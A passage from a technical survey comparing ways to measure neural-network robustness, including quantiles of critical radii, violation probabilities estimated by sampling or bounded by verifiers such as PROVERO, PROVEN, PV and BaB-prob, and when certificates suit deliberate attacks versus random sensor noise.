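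A few very large radii have little effect on the median, but the median also doesn't reflect how small the radii in the lower half are. Network Q's median would still be 1.6 if class B's radii fell to zero.

The full curve of robust accuracy against ε avoids most of these problems if it counts misclassified images as failures, but it does not show which images fail. Across pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the rank correlation between the radii of the same test images averaged only 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order on both networks. Two networks with identical curves may therefore be vulnerable on quite different images.

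### A low quantile with a confidence interval

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, recommend reporting a low quantile of the critical radii. Their robustness margin is a distance, unlike the margin between class scores. The user chooses a tolerable share of failures, say 5%, and the robustness margin is the ε at which that share of correctly classified inputs is no longer robust. The 5% is a share of inputs, unlike a violation probability, which is defined over random perturbations.

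Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers find it easier to choose an acceptable failure rate than an ε. But the chosen rate affects how networks rank. At a 5% failure rate, the 512-neuron and 1,024-neuron networks tied, although the larger one has a much higher mean radius.

A sample of images gives only an estimate of the quantile, so Kielhöfer and colleagues add a confidence interval. One version makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the radii and uses the binomial distribution to choose two of them as the endpoints. With 100 radii and a 5% quantile, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest radius to the eleventh-smallest. This method needs a reasonably large sample. With ten radii, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all lie above the true quantile, in which case the whole interval is too high.

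The other version assumes that the radii are log-normal. If their logarithms have mean m and standard deviation s, the estimated 5% quantile is exp(m − 1.645s), and a standard formula gives the interval around it. Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the two versions by drawing repeated samples from the radii of three MNIST networks. The log-normal version needed about 100 radii to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, while the version without that assumption needed at least 200. With too few radii, both versions usually gave overlapping intervals rather than the wrong ranking.

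The saving depends on the log-normal fitting well at its lower end, which contains the 5% quantile but only about five radii from a sample of 100. All three networks had ordinary training, but the log-normal did not fit the radii of most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues tested. The version without the assumption is safer for those networks, even though it needs about twice as many radii.

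## Robustness as a probability of failure

Two inputs can have the same critical radius even if the network misclassifies half of the surrounding ball for one and only a small part of it for the other. The violation probability distinguishes them by measuring how likely a perturbation drawn from a stated distribution is to change the classification. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* because a counterexample shows that a network can fail, but not how often it does.

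### Measuring the failing part of the ball

On the small network, h1 + h2 is the largest of 0, 2x1, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The network therefore fails where x1 is at least 1.25 or x1 + |x2| is at least 2.5. If every perturbation in the ball is equally likely, the violation probability is the failing area divided by the area of the square, 4ε².

Up to ε = 1.25 the failing area is zero. For a slightly larger ball, let d = ε − 1.25. The network fails on a strip along the right-hand edge, d wide and 2ε high, and on two small triangles to the left of the strip's ends. Each triangle has two sides of length d that meet at a right angle, so their areas add up to d². The violation probability is

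(2εd + d²)/(4ε²).

At ε = 1.3 this is 0.1325/6.76, or about 2.0%. At ε = 1.5 it is 0.8125/9, or 9.0%.

These figures depend on the distribution as much as on the network. Here is the same ball, at ε = 1.3, with three kinds of random perturbation:

| Distribution of each coordinate | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Either −1.3 or 1.3, with equal chances | 50% |
| Uniform between −1.3 and 1.3 | 2.0% |
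| Normal with standard deviation 1.3/3, cut off at the edge of the ball | 0.06% |

The extreme perturbations in the first row always land in a corner of the square, and the network fails at two of the four corners. Normally distributed noise rarely gets near the edge. A violation probability is therefore meaningful only for a stated distribution, ideally one that resembles the disturbances the network will encounter.

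The violation probability can also rank networks differently from the critical radius. Suppose a second network has the margin 2.4 − h1. Its critical radius at (0, 0) is 1.2, slightly below the small network's 1.25. But at ε = 1.3 it fails only in one corner, on 0.3% of the ball, compared with 2.0% for the small network. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) points out that a network like the second one is the better starting point for randomized smoothing, because smoothing depends on how much of the ball the network gets wrong.

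### Estimating rare failures

The obvious way to estimate a violation probability is to draw random perturbations and count the failures. This works well at 2% but badly at one in a billion, where a billion draws produce one failure on average. Webb and colleagues adapted a method called multi-level splitting, which physicists developed for rare events around 1950. It reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events:

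1. Draw N random perturbations and compute the margin for each.
2. Find the level that a tenth of the margins fall below. If more than a tenth are already negative, use zero as the level.
3. Record the share of perturbations below the level and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes the margin back above the level. This spreads the copies over the region below the level.
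6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

On the small network at ε = 1.3, a tenth of the ball has a margin below 0.38. Of that tenth, 19.6% has a negative margin, so the probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.196, which matches the 2.0% found above. Estimating a failure probability of one in a billion would take about nine levels. With 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 steps per level, this requires fewer than 100 million runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need about 100 billion to estimate the probability to within 10%.

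If the network never fails, the level approaches the lowest margin and never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the product of the shares falls below a chosen minimum and report a probability of zero.

A test of splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network comes with 500 properties to check, and exact verifiers had already established that 172 of them can be violated. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ draws per property found no violation for 8 of the 172. Splitting found violations of all 172, and neither method reported a violation of the other 328. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

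The method also ran on a network with about two million parameters for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes. On this network and on smaller digit and photograph classifiers, its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Inputs with more coordinates needed more random steps, because the copies took longer to spread out.

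In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained a convolutional digit classifier normally for 100 passes through the data, then for 100 more with Wong and Kolter's certified training method, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 of these. At intervals they estimated the violation probability for 50 test images under uniform noise. The training made the network more robust at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 passes, so training against small perturbations eventually made the network more vulnerable to these larger ones. A certificate at ε = 0.1 could not have shown this, and computing Wong and Kolter's bound at the larger radii ran out of memory.

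At ε = 0.1, the estimated violation probabilities were negligible for most images even before certified training. In Wong and Kolter's tests, however, PGD fooled a normally trained network of the same design on more than 80% of images at that ε. An attack can therefore find adversarial examples easily even when they occupy almost none of the ball.

### From an estimate to a stated confidence

A non-zero result from splitting proves that the network can fail, because the method has found perturbations that make it fail. The probability itself is only an estimate. In theory, splitting is unbiased if the copies spread out perfectly at each level, but a finite number of steps does not guarantee this. Repeated runs can agree closely and still all miss a separate region of failures.

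Independent random draws allow a firmer statement. Suppose the violation probability is p or more. The chance that n draws all leave the classification unchanged is then at most

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If this is no more than δ, then n draws without a failure show, with confidence 1 − δ, that the violation probability is below p. The required number of draws is

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p.

For p = 0.1% and δ = 1%, about 4,600 draws are enough. The number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, but it grows in proportion to 1/p, so a bound of one in a billion needs 4.6 billion draws without a failure. The 99% confidence refers to the random draws. If someone tested many networks whose violation probability was p or more, at most 1% of them would pass.

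Unlike this test, Baluta and colleagues' tool PROVERO can handle a network that fails occasionally but within an acceptable limit. The user chooses a threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error rate δ. If the violation probability is at most θ, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it is above θ + η, PROVERO returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Between these two values, PROVERO may return either answer, so a "yes" supports only the claim that the violation probability is at most θ + η.

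Estimating the probability to the required precision would take 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, or 55 million for η = 0.1% and δ = 1%. PROVERO starts with easier questions. To separate a probability of at most θ1 from one above θ2, it needs

(√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))²/(θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ)

draws, which is a small number when θ1 and θ2 are far apart. It tests a wide interval below the threshold and another above it, and halves them only if neither test settles the question. In one of Baluta and colleagues' examples the threshold is 10% and the true probability 30%, and about 4,200 draws are enough. To keep the total error below δ, PROVERO divides δ among the most tests it could possibly run. With θ1 = 0, the formula becomes (2/θ2) ln(1/δ), which is twice the number of draws that the simple test without failures needs. The difference comes from a looser inequality.

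Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 digit classifiers and on 5 large photograph classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units each. It reached a verdict in more than 95% of cases, within 10 minutes per image on the digit networks and about 33 minutes on the large ones. With θ = 0.01% and η = 0.1%, it drew an average of about 80,000 samples per image for the digit networks. DeepZ, the verifier they used for comparison, was inconclusive on more than half of the digit images at ε above 0.05 and timed out on all the large networks. However, the two tools check different properties, and PROVERO can return "yes" for an image that has an adversarial example.

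Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest ε at which PROVERO still found a violation probability of only about 0.1%. Across 25 images per network, this distance had an average correlation of 0.86 with the smallest perturbation that PGD needed to change the network's answer, though the correlation was as low as 0.58 on one photograph classifier. They suggest using the distance to compare the robustness of two networks. The experiment does not test this use, because it compares images within a network, and a network could have unusually small failing regions around all its images.

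### Proving a bound on the probability

Linear bound propagation can bound the violation probability without sampling. The backward pass gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The classification holds wherever this function is positive, so the violation probability is at most the probability that the function is zero or negative. On the small network at ε = 1.3, the linear bound is −0.1 − x1. It is positive on 46% of the ball, so the violation probability under uniform noise is at most 54%.

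*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach. If the noise is normally distributed, so is the linear function, and the probability that it is negative has a simple formula. But normal noise is unbounded, and the linear bound holds only inside the ball. PROVEN therefore uses a standard deviation that keeps 99.7% of the noise inside the ball. A strict bound has to count the remaining 0.3% as failures or assume that it never occurs.

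For other noise that is independent and symmetric in each coordinate and stays within ε, PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to stray from its average. If the linear function has coefficients a and the value μ at the original input, with μ positive, then

violation probability ≤ exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖₂²)).

An ordinary certificate requires μ to exceed ε‖a‖₁. The probabilistic bound requires μ to reach only 4.3ε‖a‖₂ to prove a violation probability of at most 0.01%, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel. With 784 equal coefficients, the ordinary certificate requires μ to be 6.5 times as large.

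In practice the gain is much smaller, because the linear bound itself gets looser as the ball grows. These are average radii over ten images for ReLU networks:

| Network | Certified radius | Radius with violation probability at most 0.01% | Radius with violation probability at most 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 0.0582 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 |
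| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 |

Even accepting a violation probability of 95% hardly increases the radius. At larger radii, the lower bound on the margin is no longer positive at the original input, so the formula gives no guarantee. This limit comes from the relaxation and has little to do with the noise.

The paper also describes these results inconsistently. The formula lets each pixel vary by the radius being tested, but the description of the experiments says that the noise stayed within the ordinary certified radius, where no failure is possible. The larger radii are informative only if the experiments followed the formula. The 99.99% that Weng and colleagues call a "confidence" is a proved lower bound on the probability that the classification holds, whereas PROVERO's confidence depends on a sample.

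### Splitting the input space

Splitting the problem into cases removes the looseness, as it does for certificates. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents PV, which divides the input region into boxes and computes linear bounds on each. If the bounds prove that the network is right everywhere in a box or wrong everywhere in it, PV adds the box's probability to a total for right boxes or a total for wrong ones. It splits the undecided boxes again, starting with the most probable. The total for the wrong boxes is a lower bound on the violation probability, and 1 minus the total for the right boxes is an upper bound. Both bounds hold at every stage, so a user can stop at any time.

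The table shows results for three of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs. Each percentage is the share of an input region on which the network violates a safety property. An earlier tool, ProVe_SLR, computed the exact share on faster hardware, and another, ε-ProVe, gave an upper bound with 99.9% confidence.

| Method | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
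| PV, after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV, after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV, after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| ε-ProVe, upper bound | 3.61% in 65 s | 0.73% in 20 s | 4.52% in 57 s |
| ProVe_SLR, exact share | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |

On two of the three networks, PV's proved upper bound after 10 seconds was lower than the statistical bound. But ε-ProVe is a weak benchmark for sampling, because if the true share is 1.43%, 100,000 plain random draws would typically give an upper bound of about 1.55% with the same 99.9% confidence. For failures this common, proof takes far more computation than a statistical bound of similar precision.

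Boetius and colleagues also measured robustness on another collision-avoidance network. They let two of the five inputs vary by up to 5% of their range around 25 starting points, and bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs. These 125 problems took an average of 21 seconds each without a graphics processor. An earlier tool needed 33 minutes per problem on better hardware. PV does not yet guard against rounding errors.

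### Splitting on neurons

Halving boxes is impractical for inputs with hundreds of pixels. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on unstable neurons instead, as the leading verifiers do for certificates. For each resulting case, it computes linear bounds on the margin and on the neurons it has split. These give lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input belongs to the case and the network classifies it correctly. It adds up the bounds for all cases, then splits the case whose bounds are furthest apart.

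On the small network at ε = 1.3 with uniform noise, starting from lower lines of slope 0, the bounds tighten quickly:

| Splits so far | Bounds on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0–53.8% |
| z1 | 0.07–19.3% |
| z1, then z2 where z1 is positive | 1.92–2.07% |
| z1, then z2 in both halves | 1.96% exactly |

Two splits are enough to prove that the violation probability is below 5%. Splitting every unstable neuron makes the upper and lower bounds equal, so the method is complete for ReLU networks.

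A split in a deep layer is harder to use than one in the first because the condition that the neuron is on or off is no longer linear in the input, so BaB-prob can only bound the region where that condition holds. One version of BaB-prob avoids this by always splitting a neuron in the earliest layer that still has unstable ones. The other prefers neurons whose splits should most improve the bound on the margin, as long as the uncertainty about their region is small.

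Wang and Tsiotras asked whether each classification holds against one randomly chosen rival class with a probability of at least 95%, under normal noise, with a limit of two minutes per problem. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Problem | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob, earliest layer | BaB-prob, best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% | 87% |
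| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 13% | 33% |
| Small text classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |

PV is better with five inputs, and BaB-prob with 30 or more. Neither gets far on the deeper convolutional networks.

BaB-prob gives proved bounds in theory, but not in these experiments. Computing the probability of a region defined by many linear conditions is slow in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each probability from 100,000 random draws. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the solved problems. This confidence is somewhat optimistic because their calculation treats the stopping point as fixed in advance, whereas the program checks the result after every split and stops when it looks good enough.

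If sampling is acceptable, a much simpler test is to draw random perturbations. If 180 of them all leave the classification unchanged, the formula for draws without a failure gives 99.99% confidence that the violation probability is below 5%. The experiments are evidence that neuron splitting tightens the bounds on networks of this size. To offer more than direct sampling, BaB-prob would also have to compute the probabilities of its cases exactly or with safe bounds.

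### Training against most perturbations

Adversarial and certified training both try to reduce the loss at the worst point of the ball. Training on random noise reduces the average loss, which may leave a sizeable region where the network fails. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents probabilistically robust learning as a balance between the worst-case and average approaches. The network must do well on most perturbations, and the developer chooses the share ρ that it may get wrong.

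The objective is to reduce, for each training example, the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceeds. On the small network at ε = 1.3 with uniform noise, the worst margin is −0.10, which gives a loss of 0.74. With ρ = 5%, the loss is 0.62, because only 5% of perturbations have a margin below 0.15. Since that margin is positive, the input counts as correctly classified under this objective, whereas worst-case training would keep trying to correct the failures near the edge of the ball.

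The threshold loss is awkward to minimise because it depends on a single point in the ranking of the perturbations, regardless of how large the losses beyond that point are. The average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations is more convenient to minimise. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk, and here it is about 0.68. It is never below the threshold loss, so reducing it also limits the threshold loss. With ρ = 100% it is the ordinary average loss, and as ρ approaches zero it approaches the worst-case loss.

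A training program can estimate this average by drawing random perturbations and keeping the ones with the highest loss, so it needs neither an attack nor a relaxation. The number of draws limits how small ρ can be. Finding one relevant perturbation takes 20 draws on average at ρ = 5% and 1,000 at ρ = 0.1%, and each draw requires another run of the network for each training example. Training gives no guarantee by itself, so someone still has to measure the violation probability on new inputs afterwards.

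### Guarantees over the whole input distribution

Everything so far concerns perturbations of a single known input, but someone who deploys a network also wants to know about inputs it has not yet seen. Suppose we draw n random inputs from the distribution the network will face and run a sound verifier on each. If the verifier certifies them all and n is at least ln(1/δ)/p, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of inputs that are not robust is below p. For p = 1% and 99% confidence, this takes about 460 inputs.

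Probably approximately global robustness, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, builds on this reasoning. "Probably" refers to the chance of an unlucky sample, and "approximately" to the share of exceptions. The number of samples does not depend on the number of pixels or classes, but each check can still be slow.

Real networks rarely pass the check on every input, but the claim can be limited to inputs on which the network is confident. Call the probability that the network gives to its predicted class the input's score, and let t be the highest score of any sampled input that failed the check. The rule is that inputs with scores above t are robust. Choosing t after seeing the sample does not weaken the guarantee. If exceptions to the rule make up more than a share p of all inputs, the sample must have missed all of the highest-scoring non-robust inputs, a group that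 makes up at least p of the distribution. The chance of that is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. However, if even one failed input has a score near 100%, the rule covers almost no inputs.

Certified accuracy on a test set can also support a claim about new inputs. The MTL-IBP network described earlier was certified on 64.41% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. If those images are independent draws from the distribution and played no part in choosing the network, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that at least 62.9% of new images would be both correctly classified and certifiable. This guarantee does not identify which new images are robust, and it no longer applies if the distribution changes, for example when a network trained on daytime scenes is used at night.

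A tester can draw a random image, add random noise to it, and repeat this to estimate the overall rate at which noise changes the classification. Each draw needs only one run of the network. An overall rate of 1% could mean that every image has a violation probability of 1%, or that one image in a hundred changes class under every perturbation. To tell these apart, the tester has to draw several perturbations for each image and report the distribution of violation probabilities.

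## Yes-or-no certificates or graded measures

A network can be nearly immune to random noise and still be easy to attack. Much of the disagreement over whether to report certificates or graded measures, such as radii and violation probabilities, is about which of these threats matters. Other objections to certificates are about the choice of ε or the property being proved, and a different certificate would address them.

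### What a failed certificate leaves out

Webb and colleagues object that when a counterexample exists, a verifier does not show how robust the network is. Their example is a network that recognises objects in a self-driving car's path. Such a network will almost certainly have counterexamples and will probably be too large to verify, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to use. Some risk is acceptable in most applications, so the manufacturer needs to know whether failures are rare enough.

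Running the verifier with smaller values of ε partly answers this objection, because it can give a distance within which the network is proved robust instead of only a "no". Webb and colleagues reply that this distance is a poor guide to how common adversarial examples are. That is true, but the frequency of adversarial examples matters mainly when perturbations arise by chance.

Bosman and colleagues object that a single fixed ε is hard to choose and does not show how narrowly each input passed or failed. These are good reasons to test more than one ε, but they are not arguments against proof. The remedy they propose, the distribution of critical radii, is computed from a complete verifier's yes-or-no answers.

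Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable share of failures instead of ε. But someone still has to decide afterwards whether the resulting distance is large enough, which requires knowing what perturbations the network will face.

### Counterexamples that people would accept

A person would accept the new label for some counterexamples. For example, a small change to a sloppy 0 that looks partly like a 6 can make 6 the better answer. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens with counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. They used a group of other classifiers, 9 for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, in place of a human expert, and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose.

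For one network per dataset, at ε = 0.03, the group accepted the new label for 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones. Afzal and colleagues checked these counterexamples by hand and found that the group had been too strict overall. They report corrected rates of 12.86% for MNIST and about 5.7% for CIFAR-10, although their MNIST counts give 11.4%.

Their remedy is another yes-or-no property. The verifier looks only for counterexamples whose label is outside the set that the group accepts for the original image. On the same MNIST network, this reduced the share of acceptable counterexamples to 3.2%, but the number of certified images rose only from 294 to 307 out of 993. Evidently, most of the images with an acceptable counterexample also had a genuine one. A violation probability would have the same problem unless the property were changed, because it would count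 the same acceptable images as failures.

The opposite error is more serious. If ε is too large, the perturbation ball contains images that really do belong to another class, and a certificate then proves that the network gets them wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images around 100 MNIST digits. They counted a success when more than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit:

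| ε | Changed by an algorithm | Changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the images that the algorithm had changed and on only 12% of those changed by hand. At ε = 0.3, a standard setting for MNIST, a certificate also guarantees a mistake somewhere in the ball for about a quarter of the digits.

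The mismatch between measured distance and human judgement limits graded distances as much as certificates. A larger critical radius is an improvement only until the ball reaches images that people would label differently, but increases beyond that point still raise a network's score when it is measured by mean radius. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that fully matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

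### Should correctness be a probability?

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that demanding robustness to every small perturbation is too strict when nobody is attacking the network. In a companion paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, they add that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. They suggest that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs.

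Mangal and colleagues define robustness using pairs of inputs drawn at random from the distribution the network will face, and consider only pairs at most δ apart. For these pairs, the network's outputs must differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − p. This definition covers new inputs as well as known ones, but the input distribution is usually unknown. They propose using a standard distribution in that case, which makes the result much harder to interpret. The distance condition is also awkward for images, because two photographs drawn independently are almost never within a small δ of each other. The paper describes an algorithm for checking the property but reports no experiments.

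The argument from randomness is weaker than it seems, because a trained network is a fixed function even though its training is random. It is therefore either robust at a given input or not. Perfection on all inputs is too much to expect, but certified accuracy does not require it. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which there is a proof, and measuring it on a random test sample gives an estimate for new inputs. A developer can therefore accept a probability over inputs without also accepting one over the perturbations of each input.

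In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) extend the case for probabilities to whole systems. In what they call the binary view of safety, engineers establish a boundary within which the system is safe and operate it there. They think this works mainly for simple, predictable systems without AI components, and favour a probabilistic view for other systems. They still consider a deterministic guarantee better than a statistical one, but infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain.

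### How far the output moves

Two networks can have the same critical radius even though one's output changes far more than the other's. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, also points out that radii apply only to tasks with sharp boundaries between answers, which excludes tasks such as generating images. Kent's alternative, the susceptibility ratio, divides the change in the output by the size of the perturbation that caused it. For five residual networks trained on photographs of food, the average ratio was between 781 and 893 when a short gradient attack produced the perturbations.

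For classifiers, this ratio depends on the arbitrary scale of the scores. Multiplying the last layer's weights and constants by 10 multiplies every score, and therefore the ratio, by 10, but it doesn't change any classification or critical radius. The ratio is more meaningful when the output is a physical quantity, such as a steering angle.

A yes-or-no property can cover that case too. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes ε-δ-robustness, which requires that no output move by more than δ when no input moves by more than ε. On the small network at (0, 0), with ε = 1, the second class's score can rise from 0 to 2 and the first class's score is constant, so the property holds for δ = 2. Interval bounds prove it for δ = 4, and the triangle program proves it for δ = 3. The same verifiers can check this property, but someone has to choose δ as well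 as ε.

### Why rare failures do not stop an attacker

An attacker looks for the worst point in the ball, and it does not matter how small the failing region around that point is. Suppose that a linear classifier for images of 784 pixels has a margin of 39.2 on some image, and that darkening any pixel by some amount lowers the margin by the same amount. If every pixel can change by up to 0.1, an attacker can lower the margin by 78.4, twice what is needed. The chance of failure depends on who or what makes the change:

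| Change to the image, at most 0.1 per pixel | Chance that the class changes |
|---|---|
| Independent uniform noise on each pixel | Below 10⁻⁴² |
| One uniform random brightness shift for the whole image | 25% |
| Deliberate attack | Certain |

The first figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. No feasible number of random draws would reveal the weakness, yet the attacker only has to darken every pixel by slightly more than 0.05 to exploit it.

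Webb and colleagues concede that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. They add that their sampling method may miss a counterexample whose region has too low a probability, possibly exactly zero.

The table also illustrates the second advantage of a certificate, that it does not depend on an assumed distribution. If the classification holds everywhere in the ball, the violation probability is zero for any noise that stays inside it, including an untested brightness shift. For a camera whose exposure drifts, an estimate that assumed independent noise would have been wrong by more than 40 orders of magnitude.

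Tolerating a few failures does not make an exact answer easier to compute either. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether the share of failing inputs in a region is below a given limit is PP-complete. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possible choices meet some condition, and it includes every problem in NP. Grading is fast if the user accepts a small chance of error from sampling. The paper's algorithm uses sampling and gives conclusive results for more regions than ordinary verification.

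### Thresholds and averages

Releasing a network is a yes-or-no decision, so a graded measure eventually needs a threshold. A threshold works just as well on a probability, so this need doesn't favor certificates, although it is sometimes presented as an argument for them. For example, a rule might require a violation probability below 0.01% on 99% of inputs. Applying the threshold at the end keeps the underlying figures available if the requirement later changes. However, a certificate's threshold, a margin of zero, follows from the classification itself, whereas someone has to justify choosing 0.01%.

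An average can hide a class with very low robustness. If nine of ten equally common classes have a robust accuracy of 99% and the tenth has 9%, the overall figure is still 90%. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) looked for such gaps in 17 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, using a score based on how confidently a network prefers the correct class. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the networks, and networks with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. Scale may explain part of that trend, since doubling every class's score also doubles the gap.

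Shah and colleagues describe their score as a certified lower bound on the ℓ2 radius, but it cannot be one for the network as deployed because it depends on a temperature setting that rescales the network's confidence without changing any classification. At one extreme of that setting, every correctly classified image scores about 1.25, however close it is to the decision boundary. The results are better read as a comparison of confidence between classes.

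Their remedy is to report the worst class's score and approve the network only if that score exceeds a threshold. The same can be done with any measure of robustness, and it should be done with certified accuracy, which is also an average over test images.

### Sensor noise and deliberate attack

When a camera's images contain random electronic noise, an engineer wants to know how often the noise will cause the network to make a mistake. A violation probability measures this, provided that the test noise resembles the real noise. At 30 images a second, a violation probability of one in a million means roughly one error every nine hours, if the noise in each image is independent. A certificate for a ball that contains all the noise would rule out such mistakes, but it is usually unavailable for a large network.

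Training against the worst point in the ball is also wasteful in this setting. Robey reports that requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them reduces the loss of accuracy and takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. *PRBench* (2025), which benchmarks training methods for this purpose, similarly treats robustness to most perturbations as the measure that matters in practice, but notes that adversarial training often lowers the violation probability as a by-product. A developer who expects both noise and attacks may therefore not need separate training for each.

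If an attacker can alter the image before the network receives it, the violation probability no longer predicts the failure rate, because the attacker does not choose perturbations at random. Certificates still hold, but certified accuracy can be misleading if the attacker can also choose which image to alter. If 65% of images have a certificate, the attacker will pick from the other 35%.

| Question | Measure that answers it |
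|---|---|
| How often will this sensor's noise change the class? | Violation probability under the measured noise |
| Can any change of at most ε do so? | Certificate at ε |
| How much must an attacker alter this image? | Critical radius, or the certified radius and smallest known attack as limits on it |
| On what share of images can an attacker succeed at ε? | One minus robust accuracy, with limits from certificates and attacks |

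Mangal and colleagues draw the line in the same place, accepting that the stricter requirement may make sense under certain threat models.

### A report that keeps the proofs

Since the measures answer different questions, a report can include both, as long as it keeps proved results separate from estimates:

| Result | Details to state with it | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and attack-tested accuracy over a range of ε | Norm, verifier, time limit, attacks | Another ε might reverse the ranking |
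| Undecided share at each ε | Timeouts and memory errors | Readers may assume that unproved images are fragile |
| Violation probability for each image | Noise distribution, confidence, and whether the bound is proved or sampled | Readers cannot tell rare failures from common ones |
| All of the above for each class | Number of images per class | The average may hide a weak class |
| Spread across random seeds | Number of training runs | A lucky run may look like a better method |

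The last row matters when comparing training methods. Someone who releases a single trained network needs that network's results and has little use for the spread among others trained the same way.

Certificates also reduce sampling, because certified images need none for noise that stays inside the ball. The MTL-IBP network described earlier left 328 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images undecided at ε = 2/255. Testing each one with about 10,400 random perturbations would take 3.4 million runs of the network. If no perturbation changed the class, the test would show with 99% confidence that all 328 violation probabilities are below 0.1%. Those images would still count as undecided in the first two rows, since an attacker might find a perturbation that fools the network. Any violation found by sampling would also belong in the attack-tested results.

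The violation probability is the robustness measure closest to those in existing safety standards. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, uses the probability that a system fails when called upon. Bensalem and colleagues show that, for a classifier, this probability equals the error rate on the inputs it meets in operation, weighted by how often each input occurs. A violation probability measured around selected test images is only part of that error rate, because it leaves out mistakes on unperturbed inputs and depends on how the images were chosen. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limited performance without any malfunction, including those caused by misread images.

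Bensalem and colleagues found in 2023 that standards and guidelines offered only high-level principles and left concrete methods open to interpretation. A developer who relies on them must therefore choose and justify the norm, the range of ε and the noise distribution.

Industry guidance has treated these as open problems. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the views of a working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways, among others. The group lists probabilistic assessment, robustness and verifiability as three separate challenges, so it does not expect a failure probability to replace the other two. It also leaves cybersecurity out of scope, although certificates have their clearest advantage against deliberate attacks.
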